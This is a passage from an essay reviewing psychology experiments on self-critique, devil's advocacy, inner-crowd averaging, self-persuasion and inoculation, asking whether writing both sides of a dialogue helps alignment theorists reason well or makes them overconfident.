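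Just reading or watching a dialogue may help too. In *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) recruited seventy adults, mostly in parks and outside coffee shops, to watch two actors disagree about what should happen to people who entered the United States illegally as children. Half saw the actors talk to each other, and half saw each actor explain his position separately, using almost the same ideas. Those who saw the conversation gave richer justifications for their own views afterwards. Another 111 people answered probing questions about their own position without watching anything, and their justifications became simpler and less qualified.

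This is a reason to be wary of a critic character who only asks the favoured speaker to explain things. Such a critic can make the exposition clearer, but people in the experiment who answered questions about their own view, without being shown an opposing one, didn't think about it in a more complex way. The experiment involved interviews about immigration, so it is weak evidence about people writing alone. A richer justification can also still support a false belief.

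### Considering the opposite

Other experiments come closer to measuring whether arguing against yourself improves judgement. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) studied how people judge new evidence about a social issue and how they test an impression of somebody's personality, two tasks in which people tend to find what they expect. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were prompted to consider the opposite, either by instructions or by materials that made the opposite possibility hard to miss. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair.

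So merely resolving to treat the critic fairly is probably less effective than doing something specific. For example, a theorist reading an experiment that supports their view could ask what they would have thought of the same experiment if it had come out the other way.

Participants in the experiments only had to consider the opposite. Someone writing a dialogue does this too, but then writes the favoured speaker's reply. That reply may expose a bad objection, or it may cancel the benefit of having considered a good one, and the experiments don't show which is more likely. They also measured bias, and a person can become less biased and still be wrong.

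### Averaging two guesses

Accuracy is easier to measure when the question has a numerical answer. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tested whether people could improve an estimate by contradicting themselves and averaging the two answers. Suppose the true value is 60 and your guesses are 40 and 70. The first is 20 too low and the second is 10 too high, so the mean error is 15. But the guesses average to 55, which is off by only 5, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Now suppose the guesses are 40 and 50. The errors are still 20 and 10, but both guesses are too low. They average to 45, which is off by 15, the same error you would expect from picking one of the two guesses at random.

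Averaging a first guess with a second can improve on the first even when the second is much worse. If the truth is 60 and the first guess is 40, the average is closer to the truth whenever the second guess is between 40 and 120. A second guess of 110 is off by 50, but it brings the average to 75, which is off by 15 instead of 20. A second guess of 30 brings the average to 35, which is off by 25. The helpful range is four times as wide as the first guess's error, so it shrinks as the first guess improves. If the first guess is 55, averaging helps only when the second is between 55 and 75.

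Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date forty historical events from the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, such as the discovery of electricity. The typical first guess was off by about 130 years. Fifty students then had to assume that each first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was too high or too low, and guess again. The other 51 simply guessed again. The researchers also averaged students' first guesses with those of other students.

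| What the first guess was averaged with | Average reduction in error | How often the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A simple second guess | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| A second guess made by assuming the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's first guess | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Averaging their old and new guesses made nearly three quarters of the students who contradicted themselves more accurate, and about a quarter less accurate. The new guesses weren't reliably better than the old ones, and the improvement came from combining them. An author who ends a dialogue by declaring one speaker the winner loses this benefit, because they choose between the two views instead of combining them.

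### Replications

The finding that the average of one person's two guesses tends to beat the first guess has held up. Steegen and colleagues (2014) repeated an earlier experiment with a preregistered plan and found the effect even when people made the second guess immediately. It is less certain that contradicting yourself helps more than just guessing again. White and Antonakis reanalysed the Basel data and found that students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with 1% for students who contradicted themselves. A repeated answer can't change the average, so it counts as no improvement. When they used a different measure of accuracy, they found no difference between the groups.

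In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) conceded that the advantage depends on the measure. They still preferred their own measure because people are reluctant to change their answers, and the instructions are meant to overcome that reluctance. This is a reasonable defence, but a benefit that disappears under another sensible measure isn't one to rely on heavily.

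One step in Herzog and Hertwig's instructions, considering whether the first guess was too high or too low, may make people's estimates worse. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 people, who mostly estimated what percentage of others had some preference, such as liking politics more than sport. Half had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. In the laboratory version, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess 55.2% of the time without that question and 49.1% with it. People who had to pick a direction were more likely to move further from the middle of the scale, although most first guesses were already too extreme. The question did help when the true answer was extreme. Herzog and Hertwig told their students to think about the direction but didn't make them write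 it down, so the studies aren't an exact test of their method.

In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) tested a method closer to writing a critic character. Participants made their second estimate as if they were a person they often disagreed with. In five experiments with 6,425 adults, averaging this estimate with the first improved accuracy. *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, explains that the researchers expected disagreement to reduce the influence of people's first answers.

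A commentary, *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, then argued that the benefit was an illusion. The original analysis hadn't allowed for the instruction helping on some questions and hurting on others, so it overstated the confidence that the method worked in general. In three further experiments with 2,884 people, *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* found that the imagined opponent helped on difficult questions and did harm on easier ones, which explains much of the disagreement. This may be because a very different second guess has plenty of room to help when the first is far from the truth, but will probably overshoot when the first is nearly right.

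### What carries over to an expert

Writing both sides may help alignment theorists because they mostly work on difficult questions. But the psychologists knew the answers to their questions, whereas a theorist usually can't tell whether a first opinion is far off or nearly right. Imagining a vivid critic might lead the theorist to correct a bad theory or abandon a good one, and the theorist may have no way of finding out which.

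Most theories can't be averaged either. There is no useful midpoint between a claim that a training method produces an honest model and a claim that it produces a deceptive one. But a theorist can average probabilities. Suppose they first put the chance of deception at 20%, then assume that number is wrong, write the critic's best case, and arrive at 50%. The experiments give some reason to prefer the average, 35%, to the original 20%, but the expected gain is small, and nobody has tested this on forecasts about advanced AI.

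At least one related experiment tested experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number someone has just mentioned. Experts who listed arguments against the number moved less towards it, so experts can also benefit from looking for reasons against an idea. But the number came from someone else, and the experts had nothing to lose by rejecting it. Looking for reasons against a theory that you have published and defended is harder, partly because of my-side bias, the tendency to accept arguments for your own position more readily than arguments against it. Byrnes began his dialogue about scheming without knowing which side he was on, so he was closer to the students in these experiments than to an author defending an established view.

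The students choosing a mayor also had a sheet with the facts for both sides. A theorist has to supply the critic's facts, and may know the case for their own theory much better than the case against it. This is another reason to start from opponents' own writings.

In the Basel experiment, another student's guess reduced error by 7.1%, while a student's own second guess reduced it by 4.1%. The difference wasn't quite statistically reliable, but it is to be expected, because two people share fewer mistakes than one person guessing twice. A theorist with a colleague willing to disagree should probably ask that colleague before inventing a critic. The case for asking is even stronger for someone who wants lasting practice rather than help with one argument, because nobody in these experiments wrote dialogues regularly enough to show whether the habit improves reasoning.

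## Why do imagined critics tend to be weak?

A colleague who disagrees with you will raise objections that your imagined critic wouldn't. This can happen for three reasons, each of which needs its own remedy. You may not know the best objection, you may half-know it and steer away from it, or you may have made the critic agree to something that rules it out.

### Objections the writer doesn't know

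In *Against Devil's Advocacy* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't argue effectively that no mind could be much stronger than a human one. The human brain is only just good enough to run a civilisation that builds computers, and he had trouble believing that it was also the upper limit of intelligence. He said he couldn't argue for the idea because he didn't believe it, though readers could also say that he didn't believe it because he couldn't argue for it.

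The second version is risky, because failing to think of an argument may only mean that you haven't met it yet. One reader supplied an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. On some tasks, squaring the computing power at most doubles the performance, so going from a thousand units to a million makes performance at most twice as good. If thinking works like that, a mind with vastly more computing power than a brain might not be much cleverer. The reader didn't show that thinking works like that, but a critic character could have made good use of the argument, which doesn't appear in the essay.

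Yudkowsky advised anyone who wanted the idea argued to find someone who really believed it. A writer working alone can do this by reading what such people have written.

### Objections the writer avoids

The essay is mainly about a different danger. The philosopher Michael Ruse had defended playing devil's advocate and accused the biologist Richard Dawkins, who disapproved of it, of "moral rigidity". Yudkowsky sided with Dawkins and explained why with a childhood story. His father, teaching him about scepticism, said that nobody could disprove that a chocolate cake a foot across was floating in the asteroid belt without searching the whole belt, but that there was no good argument for it either. The young Yudkowsky immediately came up with the argument that, since the cake is a standard example of a bad hypothesis, someone who invents a time machine will surely go back and put one there as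 a joke.

He still didn't believe in the cake, but he concluded that his mind could produce an argument for anything, and that an argument produced this way was no evidence for its conclusion. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If you would have come up with an argument for the cake whether or not the cake existed, having come up with one shouldn't change your mind. He said real thinking could force you into an answer whether you liked it or not.

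His other argument is more worrying for people who write dialogues. A sophisticated reasoner stuck in a mistaken view won't escape by playing devil's advocate, because they will subconsciously avoid the arguments that make them nervous and then congratulate themselves for "doing [their] duty". Yudkowsky (2007), in *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, had already warned that people who doubt a belief instinctively ask the questions with easy answers. He told them to think deliberately about whatever hurt most.

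Yudkowsky conceded that devil's advocacy might help students who had never thought of looking for arguments on both sides, though he would rather start by teaching them that a policy usually has several consequences, so they should expect strong arguments for and against it. For everyone else he recommended real doubt. He could easily argue that the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, was ten years away, or forty, or two minutes, because he didn't know. Someone who thinks the opposing view might be true will investigate it without having to play a role. Byrnes's dialogue about scheming meets this standard, but most people who write constructed dialogues already know which side they want to win.

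Several readers thought Yudkowsky had chosen too silly an example. They said that a devil's advocate is supposed to find good arguments, and that looking for good arguments against your own belief can expose its weak points. One, a mathematician, compared the practice to proof by contradiction. He takes a statement he thinks is false, assumes it is true, and works out what would follow. If he reaches a contradiction, he has refuted it; otherwise, he takes it a little more seriously. Another reader said that a mechanical rule to look for contrary evidence might get somebody out of a shallow rut, if not a deep one.

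These replies deal with the time-travelling cake, because a proof either reaches a contradiction or doesn't, however clever the mathematician is. Builder and breaker shares some of this advantage, since the breaker can fail to find a case that meets the rules. But the replies don't deal with avoidance, because a writer who insists on good arguments can still choose only the ones that cause no anxiety.

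A blogger called Brandon objected that devil's advocacy is mainly a social practice, and Yudkowsky added a note admitting that he hadn't been thinking of that side. In a group, other people can answer the advocate. One reader argued at length in online forums about a murder case that a break-in was genuine, to find out why everyone else thought it was staged. He learned their reasons and found some flaws in his own understanding of the evidence. The characters in a constructed dialogue can't teach the writer such things. Even in groups, an advocate who is only playing a role may be a poor substitute for real dissent.

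### Lazy about our own arguments, strict about other people's

Yudkowsky relied on introspection, but psychologists have reached a similar conclusion by experiment. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that people evolved the ability to reason mainly so they could exchange arguments. Speakers look for arguments on their own side because they want to persuade listeners who won't just take their word. This would explain my-side bias, often called confirmation bias. Speakers can also start with a weak argument, because an unconvinced listener will usually tell them what is wrong with it. Listeners have more reason to be careful, because a bad argument could mislead them.

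On this theory, reasoning goes wrong most often when people do it alone or among people who agree with them, because nobody is there to object. Mercier and Sperber illustrate this with a well-known puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show 4, E, 7 and K, and you have to say which ones you would turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People tend to pick E and 4, the cards the rule mentions. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Only about 10% of people working alone get this right. In one experiment, 80% of people working in groups did, and transcripts of such discussions show that most people changed their minds only once somebody had thoroughly convinced them.

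People also do better alone if they want the rule to be false. In another version of the puzzle, the rule was a stereotype. When it was a negative stereotype about the participants' own group, they found the right answer more than half the time, compared with less than a fifth in the other conditions. Being told to look for a refutation seems to help much less. In a similar task, where people guess the rule behind a set of three numbers, fewer than one in ten tried to falsify their own hypothesis even when instructed to. More people tried when they thought the hypothesis was somebody else's.

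An author writing lines for a critic is in much the same position as the people who followed that instruction. The author can probably find the objection but doesn't want to.

### Rejecting your own argument

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) compared how people produce and judge arguments by having them unknowingly judge their own. In the first of two experiments, 237 people in the United States worked on five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer alongside a different answer and explanation attributed to "another participant", and could change their minds.

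On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and explanation as someone else's, and told the participant that they had given a different answer. Participants who had been right were told they had given a common wrong answer, and those who had been wrong were told they had given the right one.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed a switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The rest rejected 56% of their own arguments. They rejected 66% of those for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, so the proportion with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

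The second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. Writing an argument for that answer gave them a chance to spot a mistake, but it didn't improve their accuracy. Among those who didn't notice the later switch, 53% were right before they wrote an argument and 43% were right afterwards. They abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. When they read their own arguments presented as a stranger's, they rejected 58%, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. The proportion who were right rose to 64%.

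Neuroskeptic (2015), in a Discover article also called *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, fairly objected that the people left in the analysis may simply not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. About half of the participants noticed the trick and were excluded, and they tended to be the ones who had done well on the problems. However, Trouche and colleagues excluded anyone who claimed to have noticed, and in the first experiment only about a third of those people could say which problem had changed, so they probably also excluded some people who had noticed nothing.

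Inattention could explain why people fail to recognise their own words and accept an answer they never gave. It less easily explains why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones in both experiments. But the result comes from inattentive or average reasoners solving short puzzles, and it may be weaker in people who know their own arguments well.

### Objections to the theory

Mercier and Sperber's theory is more disputed than the experiments. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, accepts that my-side bias is well documented but doubts that their theory explains it. My-side bias only helps speakers spread what they already believe, whether or not it is true. Dogramaci sees no general reason why that would benefit them, though making listeners believe whatever suited the speaker clearly would. For example, if I convince you of my views about where to find food,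 you may help me produce more of it, or you may eat what I would have eaten.

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people later adapted it for reflection and making important decisions. Responding to critics, Mercier and Sperber stress that reasoning also serves to evaluate arguments, so it does help people find out what is true.

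Dogramaci's criticism matters little to someone writing a dialogue, who needs to know whether people are biased, not how the bias helped their ancestors. Evans's criticism matters more, because a constructed dialogue is an attempt to use reasoning for reflection. *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025) quotes an early suggestion by the psychologist Jean Piaget that logical reasoning is "an argument which we have with ourselves", which could also describe a constructed dialogue. Mercier himself thinks that people reasoning alone mostly find arguments for what they already believe, or work out which choice would be easiest to defend. The theory allows for exceptions, and the students in the previous section who contradicted their own guesses may be among them, though they had no reputation at stake.

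Scientific training may not protect alignment theorists from bias. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, argue that scientists have the same biases as everyone else, and that science works because of its institutions. They cite an experiment that gave the number-rule task to physical scientists, psychologists and church ministers. The scientists were very likely to stick to hypotheses that had already failed, and fewer than 40% found the rule. Only the ministers seemed better at questioning their own guesses. Mercier and Heintz acknowledge that the task was outside the scientists' fields. They also warn against calling every refusal to change one's mind a bias, since it is reasonable to distrust a surprising result when you have strong grounds to expect the opposite. Johnson (2011), in *The argumentative theory of reasoning applies to scientists and philosophers,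 too*, points out that Mercier and Sperber must apply the theory to their own article to be consistent.

### Reading your own lines as a stranger's

If the theory is roughly right, a constructed dialogue will tend to have weak replies as well as weak objections. Because the author disagrees with the critic's conclusion, they will examine each objection closely and quickly find what is wrong with it. But they are likely to miss the flaws in a poor reply from the favoured speaker, whose conclusion they share. The critic then falls silent, and the author takes this as a sign that the reply was good.

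So rereading the favoured speaker's replies is probably more useful than continuing to polish the objections. An author could leave the dialogue for a few weeks, copy out the replies without the speakers' names, imagine that an opponent wrote them to defend a claim the author dislikes, and consider whether to accept them.

This is a reasonable extrapolation from the experiments, but nobody seems to have tested it. Trouche and colleagues had to deceive participants about both who wrote the argument and which answer they themselves had given. Authors can't deceive themselves in either way, although time helps with the first. The participants also rejected more than 40% of their own correct arguments, so an author who learns to read their replies as a stranger's will probably want to throw out some good ones. It is safer to check a rejected reply again before discarding it.

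### Objections the critic has already given away

A critic can be well informed and sincerely worried and still lose because of something they agreed to at the start. This happens in Karnofsky's *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, even though Karnofsky describes himself as "genuinely conflicted" and so had the real doubt that Yudkowsky asks for. Utilitarian Holden wants to show that a modest benefit to enough people can outweigh any other ethical consideration. He begins with the "win-win" principle: if everyone affected is at least as well off in World B as in World A, and somebody is better off, you should choose World B. Non-Utilitarian Holden hesitates to accept any universal principle, but says that this one sounds plausible and waits to see where it leads.

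He then has to choose between buttons:

- Button 1 gives Person 1 a nice day at the beach.
- Button 2 gives Person 2 a few hours at the beach.
- Button 3 removes a 1-in-100-million risk that Person 2 will die senselessly in the prime of life.
- Button 1A gives a 1-in-100-million chance that 100 million people will each get a nice day at the beach.

Button 1 is better than Button 2, since a whole day is better than a few hours. Non-Utilitarian Holden would press Button 3 rather than Button 2, because a tragedy matters more than a beach. Utilitarian Holden answers that almost anyone would drive three miles to the beach, even though the drive carries a higher risk of death than 1 in 100 million, so Person 2 would prefer Button 2. Non-Utilitarian Holden still wouldn't feel right pressing it, but he gives in when Utilitarian Holden reminds him of the win-win principle, since Button 2 is better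 for Person 2 and makes no difference to Person 1.

Button 1A is as good as Button 1 because both give everyone who might be affected the same 1-in-100-million chance of a day at the beach. So Button 1A is better than Button 3. Buttons 1A and 3 involve the same small probability, so if we remove it from each, 100 million days at the beach still outweigh one person's death. If the value of a day at the beach is *b*, the badness of a death is *d*, and *b* is greater than *d* divided by 100 million, then 100 million times *b* is greater than *d*.

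Non-Utilitarian Holden could have stopped the argument at the step where he felt uneasy. The win-win principle he had accepted was about worlds in which nobody is worse off. Button 2 is better for Person 2 only as a gamble. If you pressed it instead of Button 3 for 100 million people, you would expect one of them to die as a result, and that person would be much worse off. He could have accepted the principle for outcomes and refused to extend it to risks, but he never considers this.

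The critic does raise strong objections later. He says that his opponent sounds like the villain of a superhero film, and that morality also includes questions about lying and about what you owe to people you have hurt. Utilitarian Holden replies that, "as long as you're accepting the 'win-win' principle", helping enough people can justify any wrong. The critic had accepted that principle to see where it led, but Utilitarian Holden now treats it as established. In the companion dialogue, *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, Karnofsky advises readers who find one part of an argument unconvincing to pretend they accept it for the rest of the piece. That is sensible advice for readers trying to follow an argument, but a critic who takes it has nothing left to object to by the end.

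The companion dialogue asks whether it is good for additional happy people to exist. Its critic accepts that one possible world is better than a second, and the second better than a third, but dislikes the implication that the first is better than the third. He ends up feeling "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative". A reader who leaned towards Kantianism, which judges actions by duties and respect for persons more than by their results, thought the critic had gone wrong much earlier. In this reader's view, things are only good or bad for someone, and these benefits and harms can't be added up across people. The reader borrowed an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. If Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than she does, giving it to him is better for Jack and worse for Jill, and there is no further fact about whether it is better overall. A critic who believed this would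 have refused to rank the worlds.

A reader suspected that Karnofsky's character Non-Utilitarian Holden was a consequentialist, someone who thinks that only results make actions right or wrong, and said that the character was "ceding too much ground to his evil twin". Karnofsky answered that the character had many consequentialist intuitions and would ideally like to accommodate them, but wasn't fully committed to consequentialism.

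Karnofsky had really had these arguments with himself, and he said in advance that these instalments were meant to answer initial or basic objections, with more sophisticated ones to come. He doesn't seem to have taken the critic's defeat as proof, since he admitted to mixed feelings at the end of the companion piece. If he had a billion dollars to give away, these arguments would persuade him to spend some of it on preventing human extinction, but probably not most of it.

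This is a good answer to anyone who accuses Karnofsky of arguing with a straw man. It also explains why the critic was limited. Both Holdens have Karnofsky's intuitions but disagree about how far to follow them, so the critic represents Karnofsky's own non-utilitarian side much better than he represents non-utilitarians.

The reader's view had problems too. When Karnofsky asked how someone should choose between two worlds if they had to, the reader admitted to "kind of dodging the question". The reader also found it awkward to apply duties to uncertain outcomes, and tentatively suggested assigning values to duties and multiplying them by probabilities, which is rather close to what a utilitarian would do. A Kantian critic might also have lost, but Utilitarian Holden would have had to defend adding up benefits across people, which he had been able to take for granted.

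Writers can look for this problem by listing everything the critic grants before the first serious disagreement and asking who would refuse to grant it. For example, both speakers in the dialogue about the instruction-following assistant assume that an assistant has one main aim, either to follow instructions or to win approval. An opponent who thinks training produces a jumble of habits, each triggered by different situations, would object to that before anyone mentioned an experiment. The author may not notice the assumption because they share it. Someone who really holds the opposing view is more likely to notice it, which is one reason to show the critic's lines to such people, as in an Ideological Turing Test.

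## Can the exercise make a writer too confident?

When the favoured speaker in a dialogue has answered every objection the critic could think of, the author has some reason to be more confident in the view, though perhaps very little. How much depends on how often the speaker would have defended a false view just as successfully.

### How much surviving an objection should count

The rule for updating on evidence is to take the odds that the view is true and multiply them by this ratio:

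P(survives if true) ÷ P(survives if false)

As an illustration, suppose an author starts out 50% confident in a view. A true view survives the dialogue 95% of the time and loses otherwise because the author can't think of the right reply. A false view survives 80% of the time, since self-written critics tend to be weak. If the view survives, the odds that it is true become 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.19 to 1, so the author's confidence should rise only to about 54%.

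Suppose the author argues with a capable real opponent instead, and a false view survives only 30% of the time. Dividing 0.95 by 0.30 gives about 3.17, so confidence rises to about 76%. An author who treats the critic character as if it were that opponent will end up 22 points too confident. Nearly all the difference comes from how often the critic would beat a false view, which the author would struggle to estimate.

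An author learns much more from losing to the critic than from winning. On the same assumptions, a self-written critic defeats 20% of false views and 5% of true ones, so a defeat divides the odds that the view is true by four and lowers the author's confidence from 50% to 20%. A win raises it by only about 4 points. Authors therefore learn most from the exercise if they are prepared to lose, and those who never lose learn very little from winning.

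Writing more dialogues doesn't help as much as it seems to. An author who wins ten of them might multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times and arrive at about 85%. That would be correct if each dialogue had an independent 20% chance of exposing a false view. But the same person writes all ten, with the same reading, assumptions and anxieties. The author might spot the flaw in twenty of every hundred false views during the first dialogue and never spot it in the other eighty. If true views also lose either in the first dialogue or not at all, the last nine dialogues add nothing and confidence should still be 54%. The right figure is probably between 54% and 85%, because people read and change their minds between dialogues.

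Nobody knows the real survival rates, but several lines of research suggest ways the exercise could make a writer more confident than the evidence justifies.

### Arguing with someone who is playing a role

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who believe the opposing view they argue for. Nemeth describes two of their experiments, both from 2001, in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

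In the earlier study, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose how much to award for pain and suffering from eight bands, which rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the other three members were scripted. Two of these members always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed, or sincerely argued for a high award, or made identical arguments for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

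Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their initial position. According to the study's abstract, quoted in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, authentic dissent was also better at changing people's attitudes.

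The later experiment tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed scripted objections. Everyone then listed as many solutions as they could. Some participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew she disagreed with what she was saying, and some knew she believed it. What they knew made no difference. People produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when nobody had asked the dissenter to play a role.

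Nemeth's article doesn't give the size of these differences, and a longer list of thoughts or solutions isn't the same as a correct answer. But there is some independent support from an experiment with 201 employees and managers, in which real disagreement within a group did more than devil's advocacy to stop people from looking mainly for information that suited them.

All these people were listening to a devil's advocate, whereas someone writing a dialogue has to play one. Nemeth suggests that role-players have little effect partly because no one can persuade them to give up a position they are only acting out. That explanation may not apply to authors, who can change their own minds at any time. But an author knows better than any of Nemeth's participants that the critic is a role. If knowing this is enough to make people rehearse their own side, an author will respond to each objection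 mainly by thinking of arguments for their original view. They will give those arguments to the speaker they favour, and finish with more support for their view than they had before.

### Believing what you have to argue

Competitive debating is a good test of whether arguing for a position makes people believe it, because the organisers assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned their topic and side, then had fifteen minutes to prepare without research. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that factual statements were true, and could win money for accuracy.

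One debate was about whether to regret the EU's freedom of movement. A related statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated how likely a particular side was to win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms. This measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking.

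The two sides had the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After fifteen minutes' preparation, their beliefs were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards whatever suited its argument. They were also 5.9 points apart in their confidence about the other rooms. The two sides moved in opposite directions, so a typical debater moved about half as far as these gaps, or three to four points. Before the debate, the sides did not reliably differ in how they divided money between charities related to the topic. Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory experiments.

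An hour of debate didn't undo the shift. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, while the gap in confidence widened to about 8. The debaters had listened, since they reported more arguments for the other side than before, but this didn't bring the two sides together. A prize ten times as large had no clear effect either. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs, but their confidence shifted no less. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the shift came partly from debaters putting more work into arguments for their own side. The debaters then seem to have forgotten to allow for this when judging which side had the better arguments.

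None of this is direct evidence about people who write both sides. An author who worked equally hard on each speaker might be swayed in both directions, with the effects cancelling out, and Byrnes, who was undecided when he started his dialogue about scheming, may have come close to this. Most authors want the favoured speaker to win, work harder on that speaker's lines and hope to persuade readers. They are more like debaters who also have to write their opponents' speeches. Unlike debaters, they chose their side because they already believed it, so their beliefs may have less room to move.

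A win against a self-written critic would justify only a small rise in confidence, from 50% to 54% in the illustration above. The debaters' confidence shifted by about that much, three or four points, before they had heard any objections from the other team. So an author who feels slightly surer after writing a dialogue can't tell from the feeling whether it came from the quality of the argument or just from having argued.

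### Inoculation against better arguments

The psychologist William McGuire thought beliefs could be protected against persuasion much as bodies can be protected against disease. Seeing a weak attack refuted would help people resist a strong attack later. He and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment in 1961, and Vinson (1978) sets out the results in *Resistance to Persuasion*.

They chose health beliefs that students almost universally accepted and had never heard anyone attack, such as that you should brush your teeth after every meal. Some students received arguments supporting the belief, and others worked with brief arguments against it and refutations of those arguments. Some students only had to read, while others had to write. In the writing version, the sheet gave a one-sentence objection and left space to refute it, which is very close to writing the favoured speaker's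 replies. Two days later, the students read a strong attack on the belief, then rated how far they agreed with the belief on a 15-point scale.

| What the students did before the rating | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and read no attack | 12.62 |
| Read the attack only | 6.64 |
| Read supporting arguments, then the attack | 7.47 to 7.63 |
| Wrote supporting arguments, then read the attack | 6.53 to 7.94 |
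| Read refutations, then the attack | 11.13 to 11.51 |
| Wrote refutations, then read the attack | 9.19 to 9.46 |

(The ranges cover different versions of each task.)

Supporting arguments gave hardly any protection, while refutations gave a lot. Writing refutations worked less well than reading them. McGuire thought this was because the students had to find all the material themselves. An alignment theorist writing about a favourite theory would have more to draw on.

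In that experiment, the attack used the same arguments that the students had already refuted. Resisting an argument you have already answered can be reasonable if the answer was good, but resisting one you have never considered is harder to justify, so the results for new arguments matter more here. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports an experiment in which 168 students completed every step in a single session. Average belief was 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after one. Students who had read refutations beforehand stayed at 12.16 when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but fell to 9.96 when it used new ones, so refutations alone gave no protection against new arguments. When students had read both refutations and supporting arguments, belief after an attack with new arguments averaged 11.25. A constructed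 dialogue usually contains both, because the favoured speaker answers objections and also makes a positive case.

Time may matter too. In another of McGuire's experiments that Vinson describes, students read the attack a week after the refutations. Reading refutations of arguments other than those in the attack did then help. Belief was 8.70, compared with 5.73 for students who had read only the attack. Students who had read refutations also found the attack less credible. McGuire's explanation was that people who discover that a belief is open to attack look for more support for it. In a later experiment, writing refutations protected belief better than reading them when the attack used new arguments, the reverse of the result for familiar ones.

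These findings should worry someone who has just refuted several weak objections in a dialogue, because the protection doesn't depend on the belief being true. McGuire also used the truism that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this for healthy people in general. A student McGuire had successfully inoculated would have been harder to persuade with the arguments that turned out to be right.

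A careful replication found the basic effect again. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) tested 679 students on two truisms, one about antibiotics and one about investment in education. After a strong attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among those who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. For antibiotics alone, the refutations were not reliably better than reading nothing. The students only read, so the experiment provides no new evidence about writing.

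More recent studies have mostly tested whether inoculation helps people recognise misinformation, and the results are more reassuring. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos about manipulation made people better at telling reliable content from unreliable content. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, presents this as a rebuttal of an earlier analysis of only eight studies, since the larger one found no sign that inoculation simply makes people distrust everything. The question is unresolved, because another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments, found that such training didn't improve people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content.

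Even if inoculation does improve judgement in these cases, the designers of the games and videos knew which content was unreliable, whereas a dialogue writer chooses which objections to refute without knowing whether the view is true. Overrating the critic could also make a writer too confident. In several experiments, people who had resisted an attack on their opinion became more certain of it, but only if they believed the attack was strong. A writer who is sure that the critic character is a steelman meets that condition, even if the character is not one.

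### When the author decides who was right

A dialogue with a plot can also make a view look proven when events in the story confirm it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned films such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They would ask whether building a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet, though they didn't think the films were prophecies.

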